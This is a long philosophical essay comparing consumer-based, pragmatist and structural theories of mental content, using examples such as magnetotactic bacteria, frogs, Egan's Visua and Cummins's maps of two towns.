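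One way to stop the regress is to say that thoughts need no user. Philosophers who keep the user say that it need not understand anything. The user can be a consumer, a mechanism that responds to the vehicle and whose success depends on whether the vehicle matches the world. The mechanism that shoots out a frog's tongue responds to signals from the eyes and succeeds only if there is food where the tongue lands, but it has no thoughts about signals or food.

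### Millikan's producers and consumers

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) distinguishes upstream principles, which concern a state's causes, from downstream principles, which concern its effects. Consumer theories are mainly downstream. The American philosopher Ruth Millikan presented the best-known one in a 1984 book.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004, revised 2022) explains, Millikan treats every representation as a message from a producer to at least one consumer. Natural selection or learning has fitted the two to work together. When a beaver slaps its tail on the water to warn of danger, it is the producer, and the other beavers that dive for cover are the consumers. Inside a frog, the visual system is the producer and the tongue mechanism is the consumer.

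Millikan's account relies on a historical notion of function. A mechanism's function is whatever earlier mechanisms of its kind did that explains why the kind survived. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped animals leave offspring, so pumping is the heart's function. A diseased heart still has this function even if it cannot pump.

Millikan determines a vehicle's content by looking at past occasions when consumers of that kind succeeded and asking what the vehicle had to correspond to for them to succeed in the way they did. She calls such a condition "Normal". For beavers, a splash at a certain place and time had to correspond to danger at that place and time. Honeybees use a richer code, in which the length and direction of a dance correspond to the distance and direction of nectar. The bees' history of finding nectar distinguishes this structural correspondence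 from the others the dance happens to have.

"Normal" conditions, in Millikan's sense, can be rare. Suppose that a needless dive uses one unit of a beaver's energy, while staying on the surface when a predator is near loses the beaver 50 units on average. Diving is then worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above 1 in 50. Selection could preserve the habit even if 19 splashes in 20 were false alarms. On Millikan's account every splash would still mean danger, because only the true alarms explain why beavers dive. Such a signal would be a problem for a theory based on correlation, since most splashes would occur when there was no danger.

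### Magnetic bacteria

An example from the philosopher Fred Dretske has become a standard test for these theories. Some ocean bacteria cannot survive in oxygen-rich water. Each contains a chain of tiny magnets called magnetosomes. According to an article in Strange Horizons, the chain sits rigidly in the cell, so the whole cell lines up with the local magnetic field. Rotating filaments called flagella then drive the cell forward.

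In the northern hemisphere, the Earth's field points north and down into the ground. If the Earth were a simple bar magnet, the field's angle below the horizontal, I, would follow the formula tan I = 2 tan λ, where λ is the magnetic latitude. At 45° north, I is about 63°. A cell that swims one millimetre along the field there goes about 0.9 millimetres down and 0.45 millimetres north, so following the field takes it towards sediment with little oxygen.

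On a theory that looks at causes, the chain's direction represents magnetic north, because the field turns the chain and oxygen has no effect on it. The course notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* explain why a theory that looks at consumers disagrees. Swimming along the chain benefited earlier bacteria by taking them away from oxygen, so the content is roughly "oxygen-poor water is this way". The two contents can differ in truth:

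| Situation | Where the cell swims | "Magnetic north is this way" | "Oxygen-poor water is this way" |
|---|---|---|---|
| At home in the northern hemisphere | Down | True | True |
| An experimenter holds a bar magnet near the water | Up | True of the local field, false of the Earth's | False |
| Someone moves the cell to the southern hemisphere, where the field points north and up | Up | True | False |

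Dretske feared that biology could not settle whether the chain represents north or the direction of oxygen-poor water. Evolution favoured a chain that showed the way to oxygen-poor water by showing the way north, so it seems to have favoured both. Millikan can answer that pointing north was only the means, and that swimming north would have been useless if it had not led away from oxygen. This is not decisive, because a full explanation of the bacteria's success would also include the magnetic field. But bacteria native to the southern hemisphere give her some support. Most of them have reversed magnets and swim south, which takes them down. Their chains do the same job as those of their northern relatives, so they have the same content on Millikan's theory, but on a theory of causes they must represent something different.

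In Van Gulick's relation, moving a northern bacterium to the south changes only the context. The chain, the flagella and the cell's need for oxygen-poor water stay the same. The bacterium is like a pilot who has not reset her altimeter after the weather changes.

The move also takes away the cell's access, since the chain no longer helps it reach oxygen-poor water. If present access determined content, the chain would now represent nothing, or perhaps correctly represent the way to oxygen-rich water. Millikan can say that the chain misrepresents, because she relies on the access that the cell's ancestors had. This fills a gap in Van Gulick's account, which did not say which conditions count as suitable for using a representation. For Millikan they are the conditions in which earlier consumers succeeded, and nobody has to choose them.

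### Frog food or small, dark, moving things

Karen Neander, another philosopher who relied on biological function, thought that Millikan should have looked at the system that produces a signal rather than the one that uses it. A frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving. On Millikan's theory, the signal from its visual system means "frog food", because the tongue mechanism needs food. Neander replied that the visual system cannot respond to whether something is nutritious, so evolution cannot have selected it for doing so. On her view, the signal means roughly "something small, dark and moving".

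If the frog snaps at a plastic pellet, the signal was false under Millikan's theory, but under Neander's it was true and the frog was unlucky. Neander's theory still allows for error, for example when a frog with brain damage snaps at an experimenter's hand.

The philosopher Paul Pietroski imagined a more extreme case. Creatures called kimu enjoy seeing red, and every morning they climb a hill to look at the sunrise or some red flowers. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, so this habit keeps the kimu alive, although they might never have seen a snorf. On Millikan's theory, the brain state that red things cause in the kimu means "no snorf this way", and they have no representation of red. Pietroski points out that the kimu would walk into a crowd of snorf to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts the result and argues that what a state represents need not be what causes it.

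The content Neander assigns to a frog's or kimu's representations better predicts what the animal will approach, while the content Millikan assigns better explains why such animals still exist. Pietroski's example is a serious problem for anyone who wants content to explain an individual animal's behaviour, because avoiding snorfs plays no part in how a kimu chooses its path.

### Shea on exploited relations

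The British philosopher Nicholas Shea agrees that success helps to fix content, but he does not divide a system into producers and consumers. Many parts of the brain are too interconnected for that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his book *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) picks out representational systems by how they bring about certain outcomes, which he calls their task functions:

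- The system produces the outcome robustly, in response to a range of inputs and in a range of conditions.
- Natural selection, learning or the outcome's contribution to the system's own survival has stabilised it, or a designer has given the system that purpose.
- The system produces the outcome by means of internal components that stand in exploitable relations to its surroundings.

An exploitable relation may be a correlation or a structural correspondence. Forty pebbles can mirror the junctions of a town, but nothing uses the "links" between the pebbles to navigate. If a rat's brain has connections that mirror the paths in a maze, and the rat plans its route by running through those connections, it exploits the correspondence. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) concludes from Shea's emphasis on use that researchers must trace the internal workings of language models to learn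 what the models represent.

A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes does not meet Shea's first condition, but it would barely meet it if it also closed them when the light changed. By the same test, a bacterium that relied on magnets alone would represent nothing, but it might represent something if it also responded directly to oxygen. It is hard to see why a second input should make so much difference, and some critics say that Shea's distinction between representational systems and others does not matter for explanation.

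### Bickhard on detecting error

When the transplanted bacterium swims to its death, nothing in it registers a mistake. The American philosopher and psychologist Mark Bickhard takes cases like this to show that historical accounts leave out an essential requirement, that the system itself be able to detect when its representations are false. Detecting the bacterium's error would require comparing the chain's content, which depends on the history of the species, with where the oxygen actually is. A biologist can make this comparison, but the bacterium can't. Yet animals learn from their mistakes, and to do so they must be able to detect them.

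An animal cannot check a representation by comparing it directly with the world, because looking at the world only gives it another representation. Bickhard's solution is to treat representing as anticipating the results of action. For example, a frog's internal state would indicate that flicking its tongue in a certain direction will lead to eating. If the frog flicks its tongue and nothing reaches its mouth, the indication was false, and that failure can change what the frog does next without any inner user having to understand it.

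This requirement excludes a bacterium that relies on magnets alone, though a cell that turned back when oxygen rose might meet it. The requirement is plausible only for a system's representations in general, since people have many false beliefs they will never discover. It also makes explaining how states can be about distant things harder. A pellet that felt and tasted like a fly would meet the frog's expectation, so the frog's state might be about sensations in the mouth instead of flies. Pesonen's account of mental models had the same problem with predictions about a desk.

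### Ramsey's relay objection

The American philosopher William Ramsey argues that a state must do the job of a representation to count as one. When someone pulls a gun's trigger, the firing pin moves and sets off the cartridge. The pin's movement correlates with the pull, and the gun works only if it does, but nobody needs to say that the pin represents the trigger, because it only transmits the effect of the pull to the cartridge. Rupert reports in *Representation and Mental Representation* that Ramsey thinks some naturalistic theories of content apply to states that are likewise mere causal mediators. The objection is especially strong in the case of the bacterium. Its magnets are fixed rigidly in the cell, so the field simply turns the cell, and no other part of the cell reads the magnets' direction.

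Rupert replies with an idea of Dretske's. Suppose a brain state occurs in a farmhand whenever she sees a cow, and sometimes when she mistakes a horse for one. The state causes her to fetch a milking stool. Only its physical properties move her legs, so in that respect it is a relay. But it causes her to fetch a stool rather than a saddle because, in the past, fetching a stool when the state occurred led to success if a cow was there, and that success strengthened the connection between the state and the action. The state's content therefore explains how the causal chain came to exist, although the content is not part of that chain.

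A gunsmith also fits a firing pin because its movement depends on the trigger, so Dretske's idea alone would not exclude the pin. Rupert adds that a mental representation must belong to a system that produces intelligent behaviour and must get its role from distinctively cognitive processes, such as learning from errors. Neither the pin nor the magnets would qualify. This addition is reasonable, but it means that having a consumer is not enough to make something a mental representation.

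Other philosophers count very simple states as representations. Artiga (2024) uses "liberal" for the view that mere detectors can be representations, which would include firing patterns in the eye's light-sensitive cells. Tyler Burge objects to liberal theories because he thinks attributing representations to plants and bacteria explains nothing. Patrick Butlin proposes instead that a consumer must have separate processes for generating behaviour and for adjusting it to the surroundings. The bacterium is a hard case for his test, since its flagella drive it forward in any case and its magnets only steer. *Para uma biosemântica deflacionária* (2026) attributes semantic content to the behaviour of such organisms without attributing representations to them.

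*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) makes almost the opposite complaint. It accepts that natural selection involves no content, but argues that Millikan relies on an organised use of states that presupposes a system that uses content. If so, her theory cannot explain how the first representations arose. She could reply by describing the use in purely causal terms, as movements of a tongue that sometimes bring in food. But the simpler that description is, the more the frog's signal resembles a firing pin. A consumer has to be simple enough to stop the regress, yet do more with the vehicle than pass on a cause. Learning seems the most promising way to meet both requirements, because it can adjust a response to the world without anything inside the animal understanding the signal.

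The philosopher Rosa Cao, who wrote *Putting representations to use* (2022), is more relaxed about the word "representation". In a podcast from The Transmitter (2025), she said that people could keep using it for states that have little to do with mental representation, as long as they did not confuse the two and claim to have explained something. Edouard Machery replied that neuroscientists already distinguish them. The slides of a talk by Cao suggest that theories of representation combine a physical vehicle, informational content and a function, and differ mainly over what the function is.

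Researchers' usage gives consumer theories little support. *Precis of "Investigating the Concept of Representation in the Neural and Psychological Sciences"* (Favela and Machery 2024) reports a survey of neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers. They were equally willing to call a brain state a representation whether or not they were told it had a function. This does not refute Millikan's theory, which is about what representations are, not how people talk. But it suggests that a neuroscientist who says an area represents a stimulus may not mean that anything in the brain uses the signal. Separate experiments are needed to establish that.

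### Whether a consumer is one of Van Gulick's users

Van Gulick describes a user by its causal structure, so a consumer can be a user in his sense. But a frog's tongue mechanism has only causal access to flies, since it cannot learn about them or predict their behavior. The whole frog can do a little of both, so it fits his description better.

His users also include some that are not consumers in Millikan's sense, such as an experimenter who works out a rat's position from its neurons. Nothing has fitted the neurons and the experimenter to work together, so on Millikan's theory the neurons' content does not depend on her.

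Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, describe a case closer to Van Gulick's view. The signals leaving the eye contain information about which object is in view, but in a form that takes a lot of processing to extract. One could say they represent the object for the animal whose brain can do this, but not for an eavesdropper with less computing power. Similarly, an encrypted file represents its original contents only for those who have the key. Baker and colleagues also distinguish information a system could use from information it does use. Van Gulick's "access" could mean either, whereas Millikan requires that consumers actually used such states in the past.

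Millikan's theory is therefore a narrower version of the claim that access makes content. It counts only access by consumers that evolved or learned to work with the producer, and only when that access explains why they persist. It also rules out content that no consumer exploits, though some philosophers think such content exists.

### Whether history makes content less contextual

On Millikan's account, history fixes the content of a bacterium's chain, and nothing that happens to the bacterium now can change it. A biologist can say what the chain represents without adding "for this user, in this place". In that respect, her account is less contextual than Van Gulick's.

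But it has replaced the present context with a past one. Suppose that an exact copy of a magnetic bacterium forms by chance in the same pond. The copy swims down just as well, but it has no ancestors, so on Millikan's theory its chain represents nothing. Donald Davidson's version of this example is Swampman, an exact physical copy of Davidson that forms by accident. Many people find it incredible that Swampman would have no beliefs. Millikan answers that they are making the same kind of mistake as someone in 1700 who thought there could be water without H₂O.

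History also helps with Putnam's traveller to Twin Earth, because present access could not explain his use of the word "water". Like the transplanted bacterium, he keeps the content he acquired elsewhere.

Bence Nanay avoids the problem of Swampman by defining a trait's function as what would contribute to the organism's fitness, whatever its past. This definition allows Swampman's states to have content from the start, but it again makes content depend on the organism's present situation.

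Philosophers who rely on selection history must say how much of it counts. According to the Bioengineering Hyperbook, magnetosomes may first have protected cells from harmful forms of oxygen and only later have guided their swimming. Some philosophers count only recent selection, which makes navigation the function of the magnetosome chain, but "recent" has no exact limit. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Millikan grants that what selection has favoured is often vague. She argues against Daniel Dennett that this vagueness is local and that most contents are determinate within quite narrow limits.

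Even if she is right, an experimenter cannot tell what a rat's neurons represent just by recording them, because two rats with the same activity could have different histories. If the rat learned to use a signal in the laboratory, the experimenter can watch that history. For inherited signals, biologists have to infer what helped the rat's ancestors survive.

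## Content as the theorist's description

Neuroscientists often say that a cell represents an edge or a place without asking what helped the animal's ancestors survive. In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, the philosopher Frances Egan argues that they can do this because their explanatory interests help determine what the cell represents. Her account is the leading version of content pragmatism, which holds that the vehicles in a brain are real but that theorists assign content to them to explain what the animal can do.

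In *How to think about mental content*, Egan (2013) places her view between two others. Jerry Fodor held that mental states have their contents essentially, so a state with a different content would be a different kind of state. Noam Chomsky held that "representing an edge" is loose talk that sorts structures by their role in processing and does not relate them to edges. Egan agrees with Chomsky that such talk is outside the theory proper, but thinks scientists need it to show what the theory explains.

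### One filter, two descriptions

Her main example comes from the neuroscientist David Marr's 1982 theory of vision. An early stage of the visual system filters the intensities of light at points in the retinal image. Mathematically, it blurs the image with a Gaussian, or bell curve, and then applies the Laplacian, a second derivative. Where the output changes sign, the intensity is changing sharply. Marr called such a point a zero-crossing.

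A simplified filter for one row of points shows how this works. It first replaces each number with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour. Then, for each smoothed number, it adds the two neighbours and subtracts twice the number itself. Suppose the row continues at 10 on the left and 50 on the right.

| Point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
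| Smoothed | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Output | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | −10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |

The output changes sign between points 4 and 5, where the input jumps.

This description doesn't mention light. The filter would do the same arithmetic if its inputs came from sounds, or if it were part of a brain in a vat. Egan holds that the mathematical description specifies what kind of device the filter is. On this description the vehicles represent only numbers, which she calls their mathematical content. She says the same about reaching for an object, where the brain subtracts the hand's position from the target's. A sailor who knows where his ship and some buried treasure lie relative to his home port could work out his course by the same subtraction.

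But vision scientists want to know how an animal sees, so they also need a fact about its normal surroundings. Sharp changes in intensity that appear at several scales of blurring usually come from physical boundaries, such as the side of a table. The scientists can then say that a structure the visual system builds from zero-crossings represents an edge. Egan calls this second kind of content "cognitive content" and regards it as an "intentional gloss", an informal description that accompanies the theory. The theory proper consists of the vehicles, the function, the steps that compute it and the facts about the surroundings. She thinks these are enough to explain why the animal succeeds.

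The gloss also lets scientists speak of error. In dim light, a shadow may produce the same numbers as the side of a table. The filter's arithmetic is still correct, and scientists call the result a mistake only because the system's task was to find edges. If damage made the filter produce 0 at point 4 instead of 10, the error would be in computing the function itself.

### The same device on another planet

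Egan imagines a visual device called Visua, whose states on Earth vary with edges. An exact duplicate belongs to creatures on a planet where light behaves differently. The duplicate's states vary with shadows, which helps the creatures see what is around them. Both devices compute the same function in the same way, but scientists would say one represents edges and the other represents shadows.

A publisher then wants a textbook that will sell on both planets, so the author writes that the device represents "edgedows", a property that covers both edges and shadows. The book sells badly on Earth because readers need an appendix to translate "edgedows" back into edges. Egan concludes that content is mainly a gloss for a local audience.

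The story shows that content depends on context, but not that it depends on anyone's interests. In *Content Pragmatism Defended*, Coelho Mollo (2017) accepts William Ramsey's reply that a mechanism can have fairly definite content in its actual organism even though it could have had different content elsewhere. In *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, a review of Egan's book, Orlandi (2026) makes a similar point with the aneroid barometer, which can also serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge. Van Gulick and Millikan could both accept that Visua represents edges and that its twin represents shadows. They could add that "edgedow" is just a less specific word for what each represents, as "animal" is a less specific word for a dog.

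The frog is a better example for Egan because the animal and its surroundings stay the same while the scientist's question changes. In her *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* and the comments below it, Egan says a scientist may interpret the frog's signal as "fly" to explain the frog's place in its environment, as "food" to explain how the signal helps it survive, or as "small dark moving thing" to explain how the mechanism works. She doubts that philosophers can settle the dispute over the frog without considering these aims. Scientists cannot assign just any content, though. Egan says a system's states could represent share prices only if they tracked the market.

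### What changed in the 2025 book

In the 2013 paper, Egan wrote that computational states have their mathematical contents essentially. In the précis of her 2025 book, *Deflating Mental Representation*, she says that all attribution of content has a pragmatic rationale, and sees little point in asking whether neural structures "really represent specific vectors". She compares computation with measurement. A bag of sugar can weigh 500 grams without being about the number 500. We use numbers for weights because weights and numbers have a similar structure, so two such bags together weigh 1,000 grams. In the same way, mapping neural states to numbers captures how those states cause one another. Orlandi doubts that such a mapping should be called "content".

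The book also applies the account to beliefs. For Egan, when we say that someone believes it is raining, we use a sentence to pick out a complex of causes in that person, much as we use a number to pick out a temperature. Orlandi asks why that sentence picks out the causes of taking an umbrella and not the causes of uncontrollable laughter. A realist can answer that the state represents rain. Egan could answer that rain usually causes the state and the state usually causes people to carry umbrellas, but she would then have to explain why these causal links are not already a natural relation between the belief and rain.

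### Dennett's intentional stance

Daniel Dennett had earlier proposed a similar view of beliefs. Someone playing chess against a computer can predict its moves by assuming that it knows the rules and wants to win, without knowing anything about its circuits. Dennett called this taking the intentional stance. He held that a system has beliefs if the stance predicts its behaviour reliably and in enough detail, even if no separate internal state corresponds to each belief.

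Dennett starts from the behaviour of a whole agent, while Egan's work on vision starts from parts of a mechanism that scientists can describe mathematically. Dennett also held that the patterns in behaviour are real whether or not anyone takes the intentional stance, so an observer who ignored them would miss something. Alex Rosenberg, whom Hochstein quotes in *When Naturalisms Collide*, accepts that the stance is indispensable for creatures like us but thinks its attributions are false.

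### Neander's toad

In *Why I'm Not a Content Pragmatist*, Neander holds that content is real and has a natural explanation. She doubts that there is a stable position between this view and Rosenberg's. If scientists will eventually stop needing content, the pragmatist is an eliminativist who keeps the notion until then. If they will always need it to explain how animals recognise things and make decisions, Neander sees no good reason to deny that it is real.

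Her example is the toad. Certain cells in its midbrain fire rapidly when a long object moves lengthwise, as a worm does. A strip of cardboard moving this way has the same effect, which raises the same question as the frog's plastic pellet, since the firing is false if it means "food" but true if it means "something worm-like". A content pragmatist would say that either interpretation may be right, depending on what we want to explain.

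Neander replies that the ecologist needs the concept of prey but the toad does not. We can explain how the toad gets fed by saying that it recognises worm-like movement and that many things in its habitat that move like worms are nourishing. She therefore gives priority to the content that explains the toad's own capacities. The cells also show roughly where the object is and help the toad turn towards it. This adds to their content without competing with it, since the toad can be right about what something is and wrong about where it is. She suggests that even if two methods of explanation permanently supported rival contents, the state might really have one content relative to each method.

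Neander also objects that an aim to explain vision is itself a mental state with content. If content depends on scientists' aims, the pragmatist still has to explain the content of those aims. In the comments, Egan replied that her account was about how cognitive scientists ascribe content, not a theory of what content really is. Neander answered that in that case she was no longer sure how much they disagreed.

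That reply is harder to give now that Egan's account covers beliefs. She could say that a scientist's aims are physical causes, which have their effects whether or not anyone describes them. But her explanation of the frog's content relies on the scientist being interested in vision rather than ecology. If that interest is about vision only under someone's description, that person's interests need explaining too.

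### Coelho Mollo's defence

Coelho Mollo argues only that content pragmatism is coherent, not that it is true. He answers the objection about aims by treating beliefs and intentions separately from states such as the toad's. A theory like Dennett's might explain the content of the scientist's intentions without making content a basic feature of the world. Coelho Mollo admits that this makes the pragmatist dependent on a further theory.

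He also denies that the gloss is temporary. Scientists want to explain abilities such as finding a way through a maze, which they describe in terms of the animal's surroundings. We could never tell from a purely mathematical account that it explained such an ability, however complete the science became.

Coelho Mollo responds to the charge that pragmatism is realism in disguise. He says pragmatists claim both that scientists ascribe different contents to a state for different purposes and that there is no further fact about what the state represents. He concedes that the argument from other environments does not support the second claim. To support it, pragmatists need cases in which scientists have good practical reasons to ascribe different contents to the same state in the same kind of animal and environment. Whether there are enough such cases is largely an empirical question.

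William Bechtel objected that decades of research on place cells would make little sense if the researchers were not trying to find out what the cells represent. Coelho Mollo answers that content can guide the search for a mechanism without being part of the finished explanation.

If scientists will always need both mechanisms and content, we need a reason to regard only mechanisms as real. Coelho Mollo argues that some forty years of attempts to explain content in natural terms have had little success, while accounts of physical computation look more promising. He grants that a successful theory of content would remove most of the motivation for pragmatism. The lack of success so far is a good reason for caution, but a weak reason to say that content is not real. Chirimuuta, in *A “Left Sellarsian” Response to a “Right Sellarsian” Proposal*, points out that if scientific explanations may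 mention only causes, their failure to capture content does not make content less real than causes.

### Finding the vehicles

Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, question the other half of Egan's view, her realism about vehicles. Suppose a neuron fires 20 times in the second after a light appears, whether the light is on the left or the right. After a light on the left, most of the spikes come early, and after one on the right, they are evenly spread. A researcher who counts spikes will find no difference, but one who looks at their timing will. To decide whether the vehicle is the rate of firing or its pattern in time, researchers need some idea of what the neuron represents, which they revise as they go. Mace and Roskies conclude that content is part of the theory. They expect Egan's view to collapse into either realism about both vehicles and content or pragmatism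 about both.

In her *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan answers that the side where the light appears is an experimental variable, not a content. The correlation between this variable and the firing belongs to the theory proper. A provisional content can help researchers find the vehicle, and they can revise that content once they know more.

Egan is right that the timing of the spikes varies with the light whatever anyone calls it. But researchers' interests also led them to study lights in the first place. If that does not make the vehicle less real, realists can argue that interests do not make content less real either. Neander, for instance, can reply that a scientist's aims determine which part of the content of the toad's state is worth mentioning, not whether the state has that content. Egan has to show that interests help to create content, whereas they only help researchers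 find vehicles. Her best evidence for this is the case of the frog, which Neander disputes.

### A survey of researchers

Egan says that her account fits what scientists do, so evidence about how they use the word "representation" is relevant. In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, Favela and Machery (2023) surveyed 736 psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers from around the world. Participants in four online experiments read short descriptions of how a brain responds to a stimulus, then rated whether it was right to call the response a representation, and rated five other ways of describing it. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Untenable Status Quo* (2022), Favela and Machery describe the study as preregistered, meaning they registered their plans in advance.

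The answers clustered around "neither agree nor disagree", according to the Brains Blog's *Commentary on Favela and Machery*. Besides the finding about functions, Favela and Machery report three main results:

- Participants seemed to have no expectation about the scale at which representations occur in the brain.
- Psychologists' willingness to speak of a representation depended on whether the activity was specific to one stimulus, but there was no evidence of this among neuroscientists.
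- All three groups were reluctant to say that a brain was misrepresenting something.

Favela and Machery concluded that the concept is unclear and that scientists should reform it or give it up. Krakauer, in *Where did real representations go*, reports that they later recommended tolerating and even encouraging imprecise use, because it helps researchers in different fields compare their work. He considers this a sad fate for such an important concept.

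Richmond (2023), in a commentary also titled *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, thinks the survey's design is poorly suited to supporting its conclusion. Participants were unsure whether to apply the word to briefly described cases, which does not show that they were unsure what the word means. A doctor who hears only that a patient has a fever may not know whether the patient has flu, but she still knows what flu is.

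The results do not show whether brain states represent anything, since how carelessly or confidently researchers use the word does not establish whether the thing exists. They give Egan's view mixed support. If content depends on what a scientist wants to explain, people who read a short description without being told the aim might well choose the middle answer. But she also says that a common purpose of the gloss is to separate accurate responses from mistakes, and the participants were reluctant to speak of mistakes. A better test of her view would keep the brain activity the same and vary what the participants had to explain.

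### Whether the user is the theorist or the animal

Egan and Van Gulick both connect content with use. For Egan, a structure has cognitive content only if the device uses it in the task that scientists want to explain. But this use only limits which contents a scientist can reasonably assign, and the scientist chooses among those that remain according to their purposes. For Van Gulick, content depends on the user's own access, and the user in his example is presumably the rat.

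Suppose two laboratories study the same rat in the same maze. One wants to explain how the rat finds food, and the other how its cells respond to walls. On Egan's view, the laboratories could be equally justified in assigning different contents to the same firing. On Van Gulick's view, the firing has the same content for the rat in both studies, because the rat, its surroundings and its access are the same.

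Van Gulick and Egan also differ about rats that lived before there were neuroscientists. Van Gulick can say that those rats' brains already represented their surroundings for them. Egan can say that the rats had the same vehicles, computed the same functions and tracked the same places as rats do now, and that scientists today may describe them as representing those places. But in the précis she holds that mental states have meaning and can be accurate or inaccurate only relative to a gloss. Martínez's objection to letting neuroscientists decide which conditions are normal also applies here, but it need not trouble Egan, because she thinks the theory proper already explains how the animal finds its way.

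## The case for content that does not depend on use

Van Gulick and Egan disagree about whose use of a vehicle matters to its content, but Robert Cummins thinks nobody's does. In *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* (1996), he accepts that use determines a vehicle's target but holds that the vehicle's structure determines its content.

### Cummins on targets and content

Suppose the towns of Barton and Ashby each have a High Street running from west to east. In Barton, a walker going east passes the station, the church and then the bridge. In Ashby, the order is bridge, church, station. A woman standing at Ashby's church has picked up a map of Barton by mistake. It shows the station to the left of the church, so she walks west to find the station and arrives at the bridge instead.

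On Cummins's account, when a woman uses a map to find her way around Ashby, Ashby is the target because that is what she is using the map for. The arrangement of the marks gives the map its content, a street with a station west of a church. The map would have the same content if it were left in a drawer, and Ashby would be the target whichever map she had picked up. Error is a mismatch between target and content. Cummins thinks other theories have trouble explaining error because they let one determine the other, which leaves no room for a mismatch.

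Cummins applies the same division to machines and minds. Suppose a chess program builds a data structure to represent the position after a series of moves, but the structure matches a different position, a stalemate, so the program rejects the moves. The target is still the position after those moves, because the part of the program that builds the structure has the function of representing that position. Cummins calls a mechanism with such a function an "intender", though it need not have conscious intentions. The same representation can be correct in one intender and an error in another. When Pavlov's dog hears the bell, a representation of food is correct in the mechanism that represents what to expect next, but it would be an error in the one that represents the current sound.

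Cummins also separates error from falsehood, because people often need to represent situations that do not exist. A planner studying how traffic would flow if the council closed a street needs a map without that street. A map that includes it is true of the town today but wrong for her purpose.

### Whether structure is enough

If the woman had taken the left of the map to be east, she would have walked east from Ashby's church and found the station, because Ashby's High Street is the mirror image of Barton's. The marks are the same on either reading, so they show the station to the west only under the rule that left is west.

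Millikan, in her *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes*, makes this objection in a general form. As she reads Cummins, a vehicle represents everything with which it is isomorphic, meaning everything whose structure matches its own exactly. But such matches are easy to find, as with the forty pebbles and the town's junctions. We can say whether a sheet of paper is isomorphic to Chicago only after specifying which marks and relations count, and often also pairing some of the marks with streets. If any rule for matching marks to places is allowed, the map of Barton fits Ashby perfectly and the woman made no error.

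Cummins sometimes speaks of representational schemes, and a scheme would supply a rule. Millikan answers that a scheme belongs to a system that evolution or learning has fitted to use it, so content would again depend on use. She finds it peculiar that, for Cummins, a structure could be correct even if it were upside down for the system and the system broke down when using it.

The analogy with maps, which motivates many structural theories, supports her. Artiga (2024) gives the reasoning in *Understanding Structural Representations*: maps are clear cases of representations, so mental mechanisms represent too if the mind uses them in an analogous way. The argument relies on how people use maps as well as on how maps are built.

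Millikan seems right that structure alone does not determine content. But once use has settled the rule that maps structures to content, a particular structure may have content that nobody has used.

### Unexploited content

In *Representation and unexploited content*, Cummins and colleagues (2006) argue that a representation can have content that the system containing it cannot yet exploit. They think cognitive science needs such content and that theories based on biological function cannot allow for it.

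Learning provides the main reason to believe in content that does not depend on use. Suppose that connections in a rat's brain match the paths in a maze, and that the strength of each connection matches the length of its path. At first the rat uses only the pattern of connections, to get from one place to another. Later it also uses their strengths, to take the shorter of two routes. The connections are the same, but another part of the brain now responds to more of their features. If the strengths did not already represent lengths, it is hard to see what the rat has learned to use. In the chapter *More about Error* of his 1996 book, Cummins distinguishes this kind of learning from acquiring a more powerful scheme and from getting better at inference.

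One of Cummins's examples is Galileo's use of areas to represent distances. One side of a figure represents time and the other velocity. A body moving at 10 metres a second for 4 seconds gives a rectangle with an area of 40, so it travels 40 metres. A body that accelerates steadily from rest to 20 metres a second in 4 seconds gives a right triangle, whose area is also 40 (½ × 4 × 20). If the acceleration is uneven, the sloping side is a curve. For example, if the velocity after t seconds is 20 × (t/4)³, calculus gives an area of 20. Cummins says that the standard geometry of Galileo's day provided no way to compare such an area with others, and so no way to exploit it, even though the area already represented the distance.

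He gives a similar example from language. English grammar allows clauses inside clauses without limit, but people lose track after about three, as in "The cheese that the rat that the cat that the dog chased caught ate was stale." The sentence has a definite meaning, though few listeners could say what it is.

These examples show that a user may be unable to exploit a particular vehicle's content. They are weaker evidence that content can exist without any use, because Galileo had already decided that areas would stand for distances, and English speakers use the same words and grammar every day. Millikan can allow for such content. Rotating a bee's dance by 20 degrees changes the direction it indicates by 20 degrees, so a dance at an angle no bee had ever used could still have content. The rat is a harder case for her if no rat has ever used the strengths of such connections.

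### Cummins's earlier view

In *Meaning and Mental Representation*, Cummins (1989) had defended a view much closer to Van Gulick's. The chapter *Interpretational Semantics* explains representation in computers as a by-product of simulation. An adding machine turns button presses into displays, and it adds because we can pair the presses and displays with numbers so that the display always stands for the right sum. If g is the function from presses to displays and I is the pairing, then g(x) = y if and only if +(I(x)) = I(y).

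Suppose someone crosses a calculator's wires so that it displays "7" for 2 + 3 and for every other sum that comes to five. In that machine, the display means five, whatever "7" means to us. Content therefore depends on how the whole device works. Cummins also said that this kind of representation comes in degrees and is relative to a target, and that a simple model may be adequate for some purposes but not others.

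In his example of a program that plays bridge, the programmer wants a data structure to represent an opponent's hand, but faults elsewhere in the program spoil the simulation. On the 1989 view, the structure does not represent the hand. The programmer may be able to fix the faults without changing the structure, and it will then represent the hand. On the later view, a structure that matches the hand represents it all along, and the repair lets the program use content that was already there.

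By 1996 Cummins thought that defining content by use made explanations empty. His main example is conceptual role semantics, the theory that a representation's content is its role in the system's reasoning. The chess program concedes a draw because it misrepresents the board. But if leading the program to concede in such a situation is part of what gives its state that content, the explanation reduces to the claim that the program conceded because it was in a state that leads it to concede. Cummins compares this to saying that opium puts people to sleep because it has the power to do so. *The scientific use of 'representation' and 'function'* (2008) reports that he regards nearly all current theories of content as use theories and makes the same charge against them.

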